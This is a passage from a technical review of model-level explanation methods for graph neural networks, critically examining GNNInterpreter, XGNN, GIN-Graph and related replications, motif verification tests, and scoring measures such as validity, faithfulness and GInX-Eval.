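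For MUTAG, even the intended pattern is uncertain. The usual candidate is the nitro group, a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygen atoms. Yuan and colleagues expected nitro groups and carbon rings in the mutagenic class. Wang and Shen say that both classes contain carbon rings, and that mutagenic molecules tend to have *more* nitro groups. *GIN-Graph* adds another group, NH₂. Vasilcoiu, Stessen and colleagues, in *[Re] GNNInterpreter*, a 2024 replication, trace the dataset to a chemistry paper that stressed how strongly a molecule repels water, one of its electron energy levels, and whether it has three or more fused rings. They use many nitro groups and many fused rings as the expected pattern, and call this a simplification. An explanation graph that shows a nitro group but no ring could therefore count as a success in one paper and a partial failure in another.

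### Rings and loose ends

Yuan and colleagues trained a classifier on Is_Acyclic, with each node's number of neighbours as the only input feature. It classified 97.8% of the training graphs correctly. Every explanation graph for the cyclic class contained a ring, and none for the acyclic class did. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the classifier very likely works by detecting rings.

A classifier given each node's number of neighbours could separate the two classes in this dataset by a simpler rule, checking for loose ends, meaning nodes with only one neighbour. The acyclic graphs are stars, paths and two kinds of tree, all of which have loose ends. The cyclic graphs are grids, rings, wheels and circular ladders, which have none in their standard forms. Under this rule, the ideal "cyclic" graph would be one without loose ends, and any connected graph of two or more nodes without loose ends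 must contain a ring. The explanation graphs could therefore look the same under either rule. Testing the classifier on a ring with one extra node attached would distinguish the rules, but Yuan and colleagues report no such test.

One result suggests that the classifier uses more than the presence of a ring. When limited to three nodes, the generator produced a triangle, which the classifier gave only a 75% probability of being cyclic. No other three-node graph scored higher. A triangle is a ring with no loose ends, so the classifier must also respond to something that larger graphs have more of.

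On MUTAG, the explanation graphs for the mutagenic class often contained carbon rings and nitro groups, as the researchers had hoped. The paper shows only a selection of these graphs, and the classifier's 96.3% accuracy was again measured on the training data.

### GNNInterpreter, class by class

Wang and Shen generated 1,000 explanation graphs for each class and averaged the probability that the classifier assigned to the intended class. They also published one graph per class for which this probability was 1.

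| Dataset | Class | Average probability | Published explanation graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | Mutagenic | 1.000 | Five nitro groups |
| | Harmless | 1.000 | No oxygen and no clear pattern |
| Cyclicity | Red ring | 1.000 | Several red rings |
| | Green ring | 1.000 | Several green rings |
| | Acyclic | 1.000 | No ring of a single colour |
| Motif | House | 0.918 | The exact motif |
| | House-X | 0.999 | A different graph |
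| | Complete-4 | 1.000 | A different graph |
| | Complete-5 | 0.998 | The exact motif |
| Shape | Lollipop | 0.742 | Nearly a lollipop |
| | Wheel | 0.989 | Several triangles sharing a node |
| | Grid | 0.996 | Several polygons sharing edges |
| | Star | 1.000 | Nearly a star |

The average probability does not reliably indicate whether the graph matches the definition. Among the Motif classes, House had the lowest average but its graph matched exactly, while Complete-4 had a perfect average but its graph did not match.

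Some of the mismatches may be harmless. Each training graph in Cyclicity has at most one ring, but the explanation graphs have several. Wang and Shen infer that the classifier becomes more confident as a pattern repeats. If so, the search would add rings as long as they raise the score, and we could learn little about ordinary graphs from the number of rings. The explanation graphs for MUTAG's nonmutagenic class show no pattern, which Wang and Shen attribute to the classifier predicting that class by default.

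Wang and Shen suspect that the Shape classifier would label a graph as a wheel whenever several of its triangles share a node. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. A classifier trained on wheels with extra edges also has to accept imperfect wheels, so an untidy wheel in the explanation may accurately reflect a classifier that works well.

A similar doubt applies to the ColorConsistency dataset, where each edge should have the colour made by mixing the colours of its two end nodes, such as yellow between red and green. The classifier reached 99.6% accuracy, but the explanation graph for the "consistent" class broke this rule. Wang and Shen take this as a warning that the classifier may overlook a few wrong edges. They ran verification tests on three other classes, House-X, Complete-4 and mutagenic molecules.

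### Nine motifs for House-X

The nodes of the House-X motif have fixed colours. The purple node is the tip of the roof, the green and blue nodes are the upper corners of the square, and the orange and red nodes are the lower corners. Both diagonals of the square are edges, so each upper corner has four neighbours and each lower corner has three.

Wang and Shen looked for features that the true motif shared with the explanation graph and arrived at a rule: the orange and red nodes have three neighbours, none of them purple, and the green and blue nodes have four neighbours in different colours. They found nine motifs that satisfy the rule, including the true one. They attached each motif to the same node in each of the same 5,000 base graphs and counted how often the classifier predicted "House-X".

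| Motif | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | True House-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as House-X (%) | 71.3 | 55.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 | 56.3 | 88.1 | 66.4 | 66.1 | 99.8 |

The correct label for motifs 1 to 8 is "none of these", but the classifier assigned it to only a third of the 40,000 graphs. It never predicted any of the other three motifs.

The test confirms a serious fault in this classifier that its 99.64% accuracy had concealed. The motif must be responsible, because random graphs without one received an average House-X probability of 0.000. *GIN-Graph* reports a similar result for a classifier trained on the same kind of data. Removing the motifs from House-X graphs reduced that classifier's accuracy on them from 99.8% to zero. The explanation graph was also useful, since Wang and Shen would have had little reason to try these motifs without it.

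The exact rule has less support. If the classifier had learned only this rule, all nine motifs would have the same success rate, because they all satisfy it. The base graphs and attachment points were the same for every motif, so the 45-point gap between motif 2 and the true motif must come from something in the motifs that the rule leaves out.

The test also lacks motifs that break the rule; Wang and Shen's appendix gives the full counts for House-X but includes no such controls. They could have rewired two edges of motif 6 so that an orange node touched a purple one, keeping the number of nodes, edges and colours the same. If the classifier had still labelled 88% of cases "House-X", the rule would be irrelevant, and the classifier would be responding to something cruder, such as a dense cluster with the right mix of colours. A rate near zero would have meant that the rule captured something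 essential to the classification.

The ordinary test data provide a partial substitute. Removing any edge from House-X breaks the rule, because every edge touches a node that the rule covers. Graphs with such a damaged House-X should make up about 5% of the dataset, because they are a quarter of one of the five classes. The classifier's total error rate is 0.36%, so even if all its errors fell on these graphs, it would be wrong about only 7% of them. It therefore rejects at least 93% of the damaged motifs that break the rule, but accepts more than half of the wrong motifs that satisfy it. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the rule is roughly right, because the classifier was trained on damaged motifs of this kind and may have learned to reject them individually.

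### A fault that training can't remove

Among motifs with just one node of each colour, only House-X satisfies the rule. The wrong motifs must therefore contain several nodes of the same colour, which points to a limitation of the network's design.

Two copies of House-X can be joined by deleting the edge between the orange and red nodes in each copy, then connecting the orange node of each copy to the red node of the other. The resulting graph has ten nodes and satisfies the rule, but contains no House-X, because no four of its nodes are all connected to one another. Every node still has the same number of neighbours, with the same colours, so after one graph convolutional layer it has the same features as the node of its colour in House-X. The same reasoning applies to the second and third layers.

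Wang and Shen's classifier then averages the features of all the nodes. Each colour occurs twice as often in the doubled graph, so the average doesn't change. The two graphs receive identical scores whatever the weights, so a network of this design can't learn to tell them apart when they stand alone.

The classifier can distinguish the true motif from the doubled one only through side effects of attaching them to a base graph, such as the connecting edge changing the features of nearby nodes. The doubled motif's ten nodes also affect the average more than the true motif's five. This may partly explain why Wang and Shen's wrong motifs succeeded often but not always.

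The architecture is therefore probably partly responsible for the House-X fault. Collecting more training graphs might not help much, but a different type of GNN could. The same construction works for the plain House. Its explanation graph matched the motif exactly, but that can't show that the classifier would reject a crossed pair of houses.

### Complete-4 and the nitro groups

For Complete-4, Wang and Shen inferred that every node should have three neighbours "in a different color". They found seven wrong motifs that fit this description and repeated the experiment. The classifier labelled 59.4% to 60.7% of the graphs with motifs 1 to 6 as "Complete-4", and all 5,000 graphs with the true motif. The six rates are so close that the classifier may barely distinguish these motifs, as one would expect if their nodes all had neighbours of the same colours.

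For motif 7, by contrast, the classifier answered "Complete-4" for only 2 graphs out of 5,000 and "none of these" for 4,994. Wang and Shen conclude that the experiment confirms their analysis, but this motif satisfies their rule and the classifier almost always rejects it. An ambiguity in the rule may explain the mismatch, since three neighbours "in a different color" could mean that they differ only from the node itself or that they also differ from one another. If motif 7 fits only the looser reading, the result would be some evidence that the classifier follows the stricter one.

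In the test on molecules, Wang and Shen varied the number of nitro groups. They generated 1,000 small random graphs and attached five groups of three atoms to each. Between zero and five of the groups were nitro groups, and the rest were filled at random.

| Number of nitro groups | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as mutagenic (%) | 1.6 | 3.5 | 8.3 | 24.2 | 60.4 | 92.9 |

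This design has the graded control that the motif tests lack, and it shows a clear trend of nitro groups pushing this classifier towards "mutagenic". On real molecules, the classifier almost certainly uses other features too. An average molecule in MUTAG has 18 atoms, and four nitro groups would account for 12 of them. Since the classifier correctly classifies most mutagenic molecules, it must usually rely on fewer than four nitro groups and something else, perhaps the carbon rings that the random graphs lack.

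Wang and Shen's unrealistic graphs support this. Their search found these graphs when it ran without its preference for typical embeddings, and they got much higher mutagenic scores despite having no nitro groups. The nitro groups in the published explanation are therefore there partly because of that preference, and the counting test is better evidence of their role than the picture is.

### A hundred runs instead of one

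Vasilcoiu and colleagues repeated the GNNInterpreter experiments using Wang and Shen's published code. They noticed that the results depended heavily on the random starting point, so they ran the search 100 times for each class and generated 1,000 explanation graphs from each run. They called a run good if the average probability of the intended class was at least 0.9, and bad if it was below 0.1 or the graphs were empty.

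| Dataset | Class | Average over all runs | Good runs (%) | Bad runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | Mutagenic | 0.999 | 100 | 0 |
| | Harmless | 0.943 | 87 | 0 |
| Cyclicity | Red ring | 0.926 | 84 | 2 |
| | Green ring | 0.665 | 22 | 0 |
| | Acyclic | 0.525 | 37 | 40 |
| Motif | House | 0.787 | 41 | 8 |
| | House-X | 0.276 | 11 | 63 |
| | Complete-4 | 0.077 | 6 | 91 |
| | Complete-5 | 0.131 | 7 | 82 |
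| Shape | Lollipop | 0.222 | 0 | 1 |
| | Wheel | 0.840 | 45 | 2 |
| | Grid | 0.782 | 2 | 0 |
| | Star | 1.000 | 100 | 0 |

At these rates, a researcher who ran one search for each of the four Motif classes would get four good runs about once in 5,000 attempts. Wang and Shen reported averages above 0.9 for all four. They must have had better settings or selected their runs, and it's hard to tell which. When Vasilcoiu and colleagues used the settings in Wang and Shen's paper, they got only empty graphs for Motif. The weight on the size penalty for Complete-4 was 10,000 in the paper and 1 in the accompanying notebooks. The code also raised and lowered this weight during the search in a way the paper doesn't describe. Vasilcoiu and colleagues tuned the settings themselves and wrote to Wang and Shen, but received no reply. Their table may therefore underestimate what the method can do when experts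 use it, though it fairly represents what a competent outsider can expect.

A user can at least recognise a failed search by its low probability. However, the MUTAG searches reached almost perfect probabilities with graphs that didn't resemble the training molecules, and the graphs for the mutagenic class didn't resemble Wang and Shen's explanation graph either. One search for House-X produced the exact motif, but the classifier gave it a House-X probability of only 0.62, so a user who kept only graphs with a probability close to 1 would have discarded it.

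Vasilcoiu and colleagues couldn't repeat the House-X verification test because their own explanation graphs were too large to yield a rule. The Motif graphs reached a size of 80 to 100 with the latest version of the code. This shows that a rule can be hard to extract, but it doesn't test the original counts. Anyone could attach the nine published motifs to fresh base graphs and feed them to the published classifier, which still had an accuracy of 99.66%. That would show whether the classifier has the fault, regardless of whether GNNInterpreter finds it reliably.

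They also removed the objective's preference for typical embeddings for the mutagenic class. The explanation graph stayed the same for 19 of 20 random starting points, whereas Wang and Shen had found that the nitro groups disappeared.

### Are larger graphs easier?

Wang and Shen claimed that GNNInterpreter's explanations were faithful and realistic without requiring knowledge of the subject. Vasilcoiu and colleagues accept this claim only for a dataset they added, Reddit-Binary. Its 2,000 graphs represent discussion threads, with users as nodes and replies as edges. Threads from question-and-answer forums average 641 nodes, compared with 218 for threads from general discussion forums. The explanation graph for the question-and-answer class showed a few users connected to many others, which Vasilcoiu and colleagues interpret as a few experts answering many questions.

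The support from Vasilcoiu and colleagues is weaker than it sounds. They ran ten searches, and the average probability for the question-and-answer class was 0.845. The best run reached 0.892, below the 0.9 threshold they had set for the other datasets. For the discussion class, the explanation graphs looked nearly random, and random graphs scored just as highly. They judged the question-and-answer graphs faithful because they matched what people expect of such threads, but this shows only that the graphs are plausible. A simple test would have been to add a few highly connected users to discussion threads and see whether the prediction changed.

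They attribute the failures elsewhere to graph size. In a small graph, adding or removing a single edge can complete or break a motif and switch the probability between 0 and 1, so the search has few intermediate values to guide it. In a thread with hundreds of users, one edge hardly changes the probability. This explanation is plausible for rings and motifs, but graph size can't be the only cause, because MUTAG has the smallest graphs of all and nearly every search on it reached a high probability. Reddit-Binary also differs from Motif in more than size, since its classes depend on the overall shape of a thread rather than on one small subgraph.

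The replication gave mixed results on two of Wang and Shen's other claims. GNNInterpreter was much faster than XGNN on MUTAG, taking less than a second per search compared with about 39 seconds. For Complete-4, however, a user would need about 17 searches on average to get one good run. GNNInterpreter's explanation graphs for MUTAG were no closer to the real molecules than XGNN's. Vasilcoiu and colleagues found that GNNExplainer produced more realistic graphs, but it has an unfair advantage because it selects part of a real molecule.

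The MUTAG results deserve particular caution because the classifiers vary in accuracy. Five retrained versions averaged 72%, with a standard deviation of 13 points, compared with the original 94.7%. The dataset has only 188 molecules. The replication's scores of 83.3% for the published classifier and 94.4% for the best retrained one would fit a test set of 18, in which a single molecule changes the accuracy by more than five points.

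### Other failed reproductions

The developers of GIN-Graph tried 1,000 combinations of settings for GNNInterpreter and got no valid explanation graph for House, House-X, Complete-4, the green ring or the Acyclic class. They blame the loss of the original datasets and a lack of guidance on the settings. They had an interest in the outcome because they were proposing a rival method, but Vasilcoiu and colleagues, who had no competing method, had similar problems.

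GIN-Graph and the replication differ on which classes are difficult. GIN-Graph reports that Complete-5 worked and House failed, while in the replication House was the easiest of the four motifs. GIN-Graph also reports valid graphs for every class in Shape, including the lollipop, for which none of the replication's 100 runs was good. If difficulty depended only on the motif, both groups should have struggled with the same motifs, so the disagreement suggests that the settings have at least as much influence as the motif.

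*GIN-Graph* reports that its method accurately generated all four motifs that the classifier had learned. Its evidence for what the classifier had learned is the removal test, in which accuracy fell to almost zero for all four. This shows that the classifier depends on some part of each motif, but not necessarily on all of it. Removing a whole house also removes the triangle, so a classifier that detects only triangles would lose accuracy too. If the classifier shares the weakness that Wang and Shen found, a perfect drawing of House-X hides that weakness, and Wang and Shen's imperfect drawing was more informative.

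Wang and Shen got no acceptable results from XGNN on Is_Acyclic, Motif or Shape. For Is_Acyclic, they trained a new classifier that reached 100% accuracy, but the graphs XGNN generated for it never grew beyond two nodes. The classifier gave those generated for the cyclic class a cyclic probability of 0.076. Wang and Shen couldn't load the original Is_Acyclic classifier because XGNN's developers had published it without the code that defines its structure. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the original one, which concerned a different classifier.

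The difference between the classifiers may explain the failure. XGNN undoes an edge when the total reward is negative. A graph with a starting node and one edge can't contain a ring, so a classifier that recognises rings perfectly will give it a cyclic probability close to zero. The reward is then negative unless the simulated completions happen to close a ring, and the generator may undo the edge every time. A less confident classifier, such as the original one that gave a triangle only 75%, might lead to higher rewards for these early graphs. If this explanation is right about the cyclic class, XGNN works worst on the classifiers that have learned their task best. It doesn't explain why the graphs for the acyclic class also stopped at two nodes.

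### Graphs between two classes

Maximising a class score produces a graph that the classifier assigns to that class with high confidence. *GNNBoundary* (Wang and Shen, 2024) instead looks for graphs on the border between two classes. It first identifies pairs of classes that share a border, then synthesises graphs for which the classifier gives both classes similar probabilities. In principle, this could help with the questions that House-X raised. A graph on the border between "House-X" and "none of these" would show which edges change the prediction, and a tester could add or remove them.

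Two groups published replications in 2025. Bertrand, Bierling and colleagues (2025), in *[RE] GNNBoundary*, used the original datasets and two further real-world ones. They confirmed that the method finds neighbouring classes and that it beats a simpler baseline at generating borderline graphs, but only after intensive tuning. The original paper had also used these graphs to estimate properties of the border, such as its thickness and complexity. Bertrand and colleagues got values so different from the published ones that they consider the estimates unreliable.

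Chatupanyachotikul, Horns and Nastase (2025), in *[RE] GNNBoundary*, also found that the method was sensitive to its settings and that some searches failed to converge. Even when it worked, the graphs were often similar and came from a single region of the border, which limits their use as test cases. If a classifier confuses House-X with eight different motifs, the border between "House-X" and "none of these" probably passes close to all eight, and a set of nearly identical graphs might reveal only one.

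## Scoring explanation graphs when the model may not use the intended pattern

Papers on graphs often score an explanation by its overlap with the planted motif, which they call the *ground truth*. This comparison is fair only if the GNN relies on the whole motif and nothing else. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, argued that the benchmarks then in use did not ensure this. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, describes four problems Faber et al. identified: default-class prediction, redundant evidence, trivial explanations, and models that are poorly trained or unsuited to the task.

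Faber and colleagues wrote about methods that explain one prediction by highlighting part of a real graph. All four problems affect synthesised graphs too, but not always in the same way.

### Default-class prediction

A GNN can learn to recognise only houses and predict "ring" whenever it finds none, as the one in *DT+GNN* did. This default can come from a bias term, a constant added to the "ring" score regardless of the input. If a tester uses an explainer to highlight the evidence for a "ring" prediction and scores the result against the planted ring, even a perfect explainer will fail, because the ring played no part in the prediction.

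When a GNN gives almost any graph without a house a high probability of being a "ring", a search for a synthesised "ring" graph succeeds too easily. Wang and Shen see this as useful, because an explanation graph with a perfect score and no visible pattern suggests that the class is a default. But a prior can easily hide this clue. A generator trained on graphs with rings would draw a ring for this GNN, and the explanation would look right.

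Random graphs provide a more direct test. Wang and Shen generated 1,000 random graphs for each of their six classifiers, matching the average number of nodes in the dataset's graphs, and averaged the class probabilities. For four of the classifiers, one class received nearly all of the probability.

| Classifier | Favoured class | Random graphs | Explanation graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | Harmless | 0.932 | 1.000 |
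| Cyclicity | Acyclic | 0.962 | 1.000 |
| Is_Acyclic | Acyclic | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| ColorConsistency | Inconsistent | 0.983 | 1.000 |

For these classes, a probability of 1.000 is unimpressive. The explanation graphs scored 0.068 higher than random graphs for harmless molecules and 0.932 higher for mutagenic ones. Reporting this difference would be more informative than reporting the probability alone. Similarly, accuracy in the experiments with people is more informative when reported with the accuracy of people who saw no pictures.

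A classifier can have a default class and still be correct. Nearly every randomly coloured graph is inconsistent, so that classifier was right about them. The result for Is_Acyclic is more worrying. The random graphs were Gabriel graphs, which join two points on a plane when no third point lies inside the circle whose diameter connects them. With 28 nodes, such a graph almost always contains several rings, so the correct label is "cyclic", yet a classifier with 100% test accuracy gave "acyclic" an average probability of 0.857. Evidently a ring alone isn't enough to make it predict "cyclic". It may be reacting to loose ends, if these random graphs had any, and a tester could check by trimming them off. The explanation graph for the cyclic class contained rings, as the class definition requires, so comparing it with the intended pattern would not have revealed the problem.

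### Redundant evidence

A house has six edges, three of which form the triangle. If a GNN recognises houses by the triangle alone, a faithful explanation highlights only those three edges and scores 50%, while an unfaithful one that highlights the whole house scores 100%. Himmelhuber found that a square or a triangle alone predicted the class about as well as the full house, which suggests that this situation is common enough to matter.

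The usual alternative to ground truth is to delete the highlighted part and see whether the prediction changes. Redundancy also makes this test unreliable. Chaszczewicz gives the example of a class whose graphs contain motif A or motif B. When a graph contains both, deleting either one leaves the prediction unchanged, so both wrongly appear unimportant.

Wang and Shen claim that this problem doesn't arise for their method, because they evaluate their graphs by class probability. They don't compare them with a ground truth, since nobody knows the true pattern that a GNN has learned for a class. They are only partly right, because redundancy limits what a reader can conclude from the probability, even though it doesn't distort it. If either A or B is enough for a GNN to predict the class, a graph containing only A can score close to 1, and a reader may think that A is essential. Wang and Shen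 suggest running the search from several starting points in case a class has more than one pattern, which might also reveal B.

They still relied partly on the intended pattern. XGNN's explanation of the mutagenic class contained one nitro group, while theirs contained five. They called XGNN's graph less accurate because theirs agreed better with what they knew about the dataset, which is a judgement of plausibility. The class probabilities were 0.986 and 1.000, which gave little reason to prefer either graph.

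### Trivial explanations and weak models

In the original house benchmark, the GNN classifies nodes by their position in a house. Any two nodes of a house are at most two steps apart, so a program could recover much of the house by always highlighting the nearest nodes, without using the GNN. This is a *trivial explanation*. According to Chaszczewicz, the benchmark study *GraphFramEx* (2022) found that simple baselines almost always beat purpose-built explainers on the early synthetic datasets. One was PageRank, which ranks nodes by how often a random walk would visit them.

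An ordinary training graph from the same class can serve as a baseline for a synthesised explanation. It contains the motif, looks realistic and usually gets a high class probability, but it doesn't show which part of the graph the GNN uses. If a randomly chosen training graph scores highly, a high score for a synthesised one is weak evidence of faithfulness.

The fourth problem is that an explainer can score badly because of the GNN's mistakes. If a GNN misses a third of the houses in a test set, its explanation graph may lack a house because the GNN never properly learned to recognise one. A GNN's design can also make it depend on nodes outside the motif. For example, if a classifier averages the features of all nodes, a five-node motif in a 57-node graph supplies about 9% of the average, so the other nodes always influence the output, even when the classifier works well. Both difficulties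 apply equally to synthesised graphs.

Faber and colleagues built three benchmarks, called infection, community and saturation, to avoid these problems. No method they tested did well on all three.

### A score that counts edges

Class probability needs no ground truth, but a useless graph can score highly on it, and on embedding similarity too. *GIN-Graph*, which showed this with a nearly complete graph and a simple path, proposes a validity score that adds a third measurement:

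$$v = \sqrt[3]{s \cdot p \cdot d}, \qquad d = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $s$ is the similarity to the average embedding of the class and $p$ is the class probability. The degree score $d$ compares $x$, the number of edges divided by the number of nodes, with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the same ratio in the real graphs of the class. (*GIN-Graph* calls $x$ the average degree, but the usual definition gives twice this value.) Because the three scores are multiplied, a graph must do reasonably well on all of them to score well overall. The method also rejects any graph whose $x$ is more than $3\sigma$ from $\mu$.

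For harmless molecules, $\mu$ is 1.12 and $\sigma$ is 0.044. A path of ten nodes has nine edges, so $x$ is 0.9, which is five standard deviations below the mean. This makes $d$ about 0.0000037. With $s=0.9$ and $p=1$, the validity score is about 0.015. The table gives results for some other graphs with the same values of $s$ and $p$.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | $x$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.015 |
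| Ring | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Any graph with one more edge than nodes | 10 | 11 | 1.10 | 0.93 |
| Complete graph | 10 | 45 | 4.50 | 0 |
| Nitro group on its own | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0 |

The score removes both useless graphs. However, the degree score depends only on the number of nodes and edges, so it can't distinguish two fused carbon rings, which have ten atoms and eleven bonds, from a chemically impossible graph with the same counts. It also rejects a nitro group on its own, which *GIN-Graph* elsewhere gives as an example of a good small-scale explanation. Any filter centred near 1.1 would reject it too, because its two bonds and three atoms give a ratio of only 0.67.

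The score can also penalise a bare motif twice even when it is the right answer, once for its ratio of edges to nodes and once for its embedding. Complete-5 has ten edges and five nodes, a ratio of 2, while graphs in the Motif dataset average about 1.36. The embeddings of bare motifs also lie far from those of the full graphs.

Real training graphs score well by comparison. A harmless molecule one standard deviation from the mean, with $s=0.95$ and $p=1$, would score 0.83, while the explanation graph that *GIN-Graph* presents as valid scores 0.63. The paper's definition also allows an existing graph to serve as the explanation, so this trivial explanation is a serious alternative.

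The published scores also don't match the paper's assessments of the graphs. For the mutagenic class, GIN-Graph's ten best graphs had an average score of 0.984, but the paper acknowledges that they did not show both of the expected atom groups. For the green-ring and Acyclic classes of Cyclicity, the paper describes the graphs as acceptable, but the ten best averaged 0.007 and 0.004 respectively.

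How Wang and Shen built Cyclicity may explain the low scores. They removed edges from each graph until it had at most one ring. A connected graph with exactly one ring has as many edges as nodes, so $x$ would be 1 for every graph in the two ring classes, and $\sigma$ would be zero. GIN-Graph was trained on pruned graphs, whose ratios may have varied a little. But with such a small $\sigma$, almost any deviation brings $d$ close to zero. Two green rings joined by an edge would therefore score poorly, even if the GNN responds to exactly that pattern. The ten best red-ring graphs scored 0.986, which is possible if each contained a single ring.

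### Does the filter remove an artefact or hide a weakness?

*GIN-Graph* treats the path and the nearly complete graph, both explanations of the harmless class, as meaningless, though it also says they point to pitfalls of GNNs. If this classifier defaults to harmless, as Wang and Shen's did, a path with no sign of a nitro group fairly illustrates the rule "harmless unless something suggests otherwise".

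Rejecting the nearly complete graph does little harm, because its atoms would have too many bonds for it to be a molecule. Rejecting the path is riskier, because many real molecules are chains. Chains look impossible judging by MUTAG alone, because its molecules are aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds, which all contain rings. A chemist who used the classifier on chains might find that it called nearly all of them harmless, and the filter would have removed the graph that could have led them to expect this.

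Wang and Shen faced the same choice in their *ablation*, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributes. When they removed the similarity term, the mutagenic score rose but the nitro groups disappeared, so they concluded that the term is needed for meaningful explanations.

The term's weight $\mu$ was 10 for molecules and 1 for every other dataset, because Wang and Shen wanted the search to pick up chemical rules from the average embedding. With a weight of 10, raising the cosine similarity to that embedding from 0.5 to 0.9 adds as much to the objective as four points of class score. The search will therefore choose a graph with the higher similarity even if its class score is up to four points lower. In a two-class classifier, raising one class's score by four points multiplies the odds of that class by about 55.

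The cosine term compares whole embeddings, including any parts that the final layers ignore. If mutagenic molecules usually have many nitro groups, the average embedding may reflect this, and the term can then reward nitro groups whether or not they affect the prediction. The counting test showed that they do affect it in this GNN, but without that test, a reader could not have known whether the nitro groups affected the prediction or only raised the cosine score. The effect probably also depends on the settings, since the replication mostly failed to reproduce it.

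The higher-scoring graphs without nitro groups show that the GNN can predict "mutagenic" from other features, but not whether any real molecule could trigger the prediction that way. A tester could look for a feature that several of these graphs share, add it to real harmless molecules while respecting the limits on bonds, and see whether the prediction changes. If it did, the similarity term would have hidden a real weakness in the GNN. If the prediction changed only for impossible molecules, it would be reasonable to ignore those graphs for most purposes.

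### Two scores called faithfulness

Das and Heindorf (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features*, use two scores for their method, DiGNNExplainer. The method trains diffusion models on the GNN's own training data and uses them to generate 1,536 candidate graphs. For each class, it then picks the candidate to which the GNN gives the highest probability. *Predictive faithfulness* is the average of these probabilities over the $C$ classes:

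$$PF = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} P(G_i).$$

*Ground-truth faithfulness* is the average share of known motifs that the explanation graphs contain:

$$GF = \frac{1}{C}\left(\frac{k_1}{M_1}+\frac{k_2}{M_2}+\dots+\frac{k_C}{M_C}\right).$$

Class $i$ has $M_i$ motifs, and its explanation graph contains $k_i$ of them. An explanation graph that contains two of a class's three motifs contributes 2/3. The motifs are the planted ones in synthetic datasets, while for real data Das and Heindorf find them by community detection, which looks for closely connected groups of nodes.

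The two scores often disagree. In the table, VAE stands for variational autoencoder, a simpler generator that Das and Heindorf tested for comparison. D4Explainer is an earlier method that also uses diffusion.

| Dataset | Method | Predictive | Ground-truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | DiGNNExplainer | 1.000 | 0.425 |
| IMDB (films) | VAE | 0.999 | 0.360 |
| IMDB (films) | DiGNNExplainer | 0.974 | 0.913 |
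| BA-3Motif | D4Explainer | 0.666 | 0.213 |
| BA-3Motif | DiGNNExplainer | 0.432 | 0.639 |
| Tree-Grids | DiGNNExplainer | 0.507 | 0.893 |

Das and Heindorf prefer explanations that do well on both. They argue that ground-truth faithfulness guards against graphs that strongly activate the GNN but would never occur in practice. It does check realism, but its formula doesn't include the GNN. The GNN affects the score only by determining which candidate is selected from those a generator has already made to resemble the data, so in this report's terms ground-truth faithfulness measures plausibility.

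The Tree-Grids dataset attaches small grids to a tree, and in its usual form has two classes of node, those in the tree and those in a grid. Das and Heindorf attribute the low predictive score on this dataset to the GNN being heavily biased towards the base class, the tree. If the tree class had a predictive score close to 1, the grid class can have scored only about 0.01, even for the best candidate. But the average ground-truth score over the two classes was 0.893, so the ground-truth score for grids was at least 0.786. The explanation graphs therefore mostly contain the right motifs for a class that this GNN almost never predicts, and the generator must have supplied those motifs.

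A simple control would be to choose candidates at random, without the GNN. If those graphs had a ground-truth score close to 0.893, the score would not depend on the model under study.

High scores on both measures wouldn't show that the model uses the intended pattern either. If a GNN detects only triangles, an explanation graph showing a complete house would still get a predictive score near 1 and a ground-truth score of 1.

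### Deleting edges and retraining

For explanations of single predictions, testers can avoid ground truth by running the GNN on the highlighted part alone. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, write the resulting score as

$$1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|P(y_i \mid h(G_i)) - P(y_i \mid G_i)\big|,$$

where $h(G_i)$ is the highlighted part of graph $G_i$ and $y_i$ is the graph's true class. If a GNN gives a toxic molecule a 0.95 probability of being toxic but gives the highlighted fragment only 0.10, that explanation contributes 0.15.

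They tried this score on three artificial explainers. "Truth" highlights the pattern that the dataset's makers regard as the explanation, "Inverse" highlights everything else, and "Random" assigns importance at random. Truth scored only about 0.5 on four of the five datasets with a known pattern. Inverse came first by far on graphs made from images of handwritten digits, and Random came first on the 800 graphs with houses and rings.

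Such results may arise because the GNNs don't use the expected patterns, or because the fragments are so unlike whole graphs that the GNNs respond to them erratically. Researchers call the second possibility the *out-of-distribution problem*. Amara and colleagues illustrate it with fragments of a toxic molecule whose embeddings lay closer to those of non-toxic molecules. We can't tell from the score which reason applies. Default-class prediction could also play a part, because even a GNN that handled fragments normally would assign one with too little evidence of toxicity to the default, harmless class.

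Their solution is to let the GNN get used to incomplete graphs. For each explainer, they delete the top 10% of edges from every graph, in the explainer's own order of importance. They then continue training the GNN on the reduced training graphs and measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs. They repeat this for 20%, 30% and so on. The GInX score after deleting a fraction $t$ of the edges is

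$$\mathrm{GInX}(t) = 1 - \text{test accuracy after deletion and retraining}.$$

A high score means that the deleted edges carried information that the GNN could not replace. A second score, EdgeRank, gives more credit to explainers that put the important edges first:

$$\mathrm{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t=0,\,0.1,\,\ldots,\,0.8}(1-t)\,\big[\mathrm{GInX}(t+0.1)-\mathrm{GInX}(t)\big].$$

For example, suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 50%. If the whole drop happens while removing the first 10% of edges, EdgeRank is 0.45. If it happens while the share of edges removed rises from 40% to 50%, EdgeRank is $0.6 \times 0.45 = 0.27$.

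By this standard, many popular explainers, including those based on gradients, did no better than a random ordering of edges. GNNExplainer was among the better ones. *GraphFramEx*, by contrast, found a simple gradient method best overall on real datasets without known patterns, and proposed a decision tree for choosing an explainer. Chaszczewicz reports that on the next dataset its developers tried, the best explainer was one the tree never recommended.

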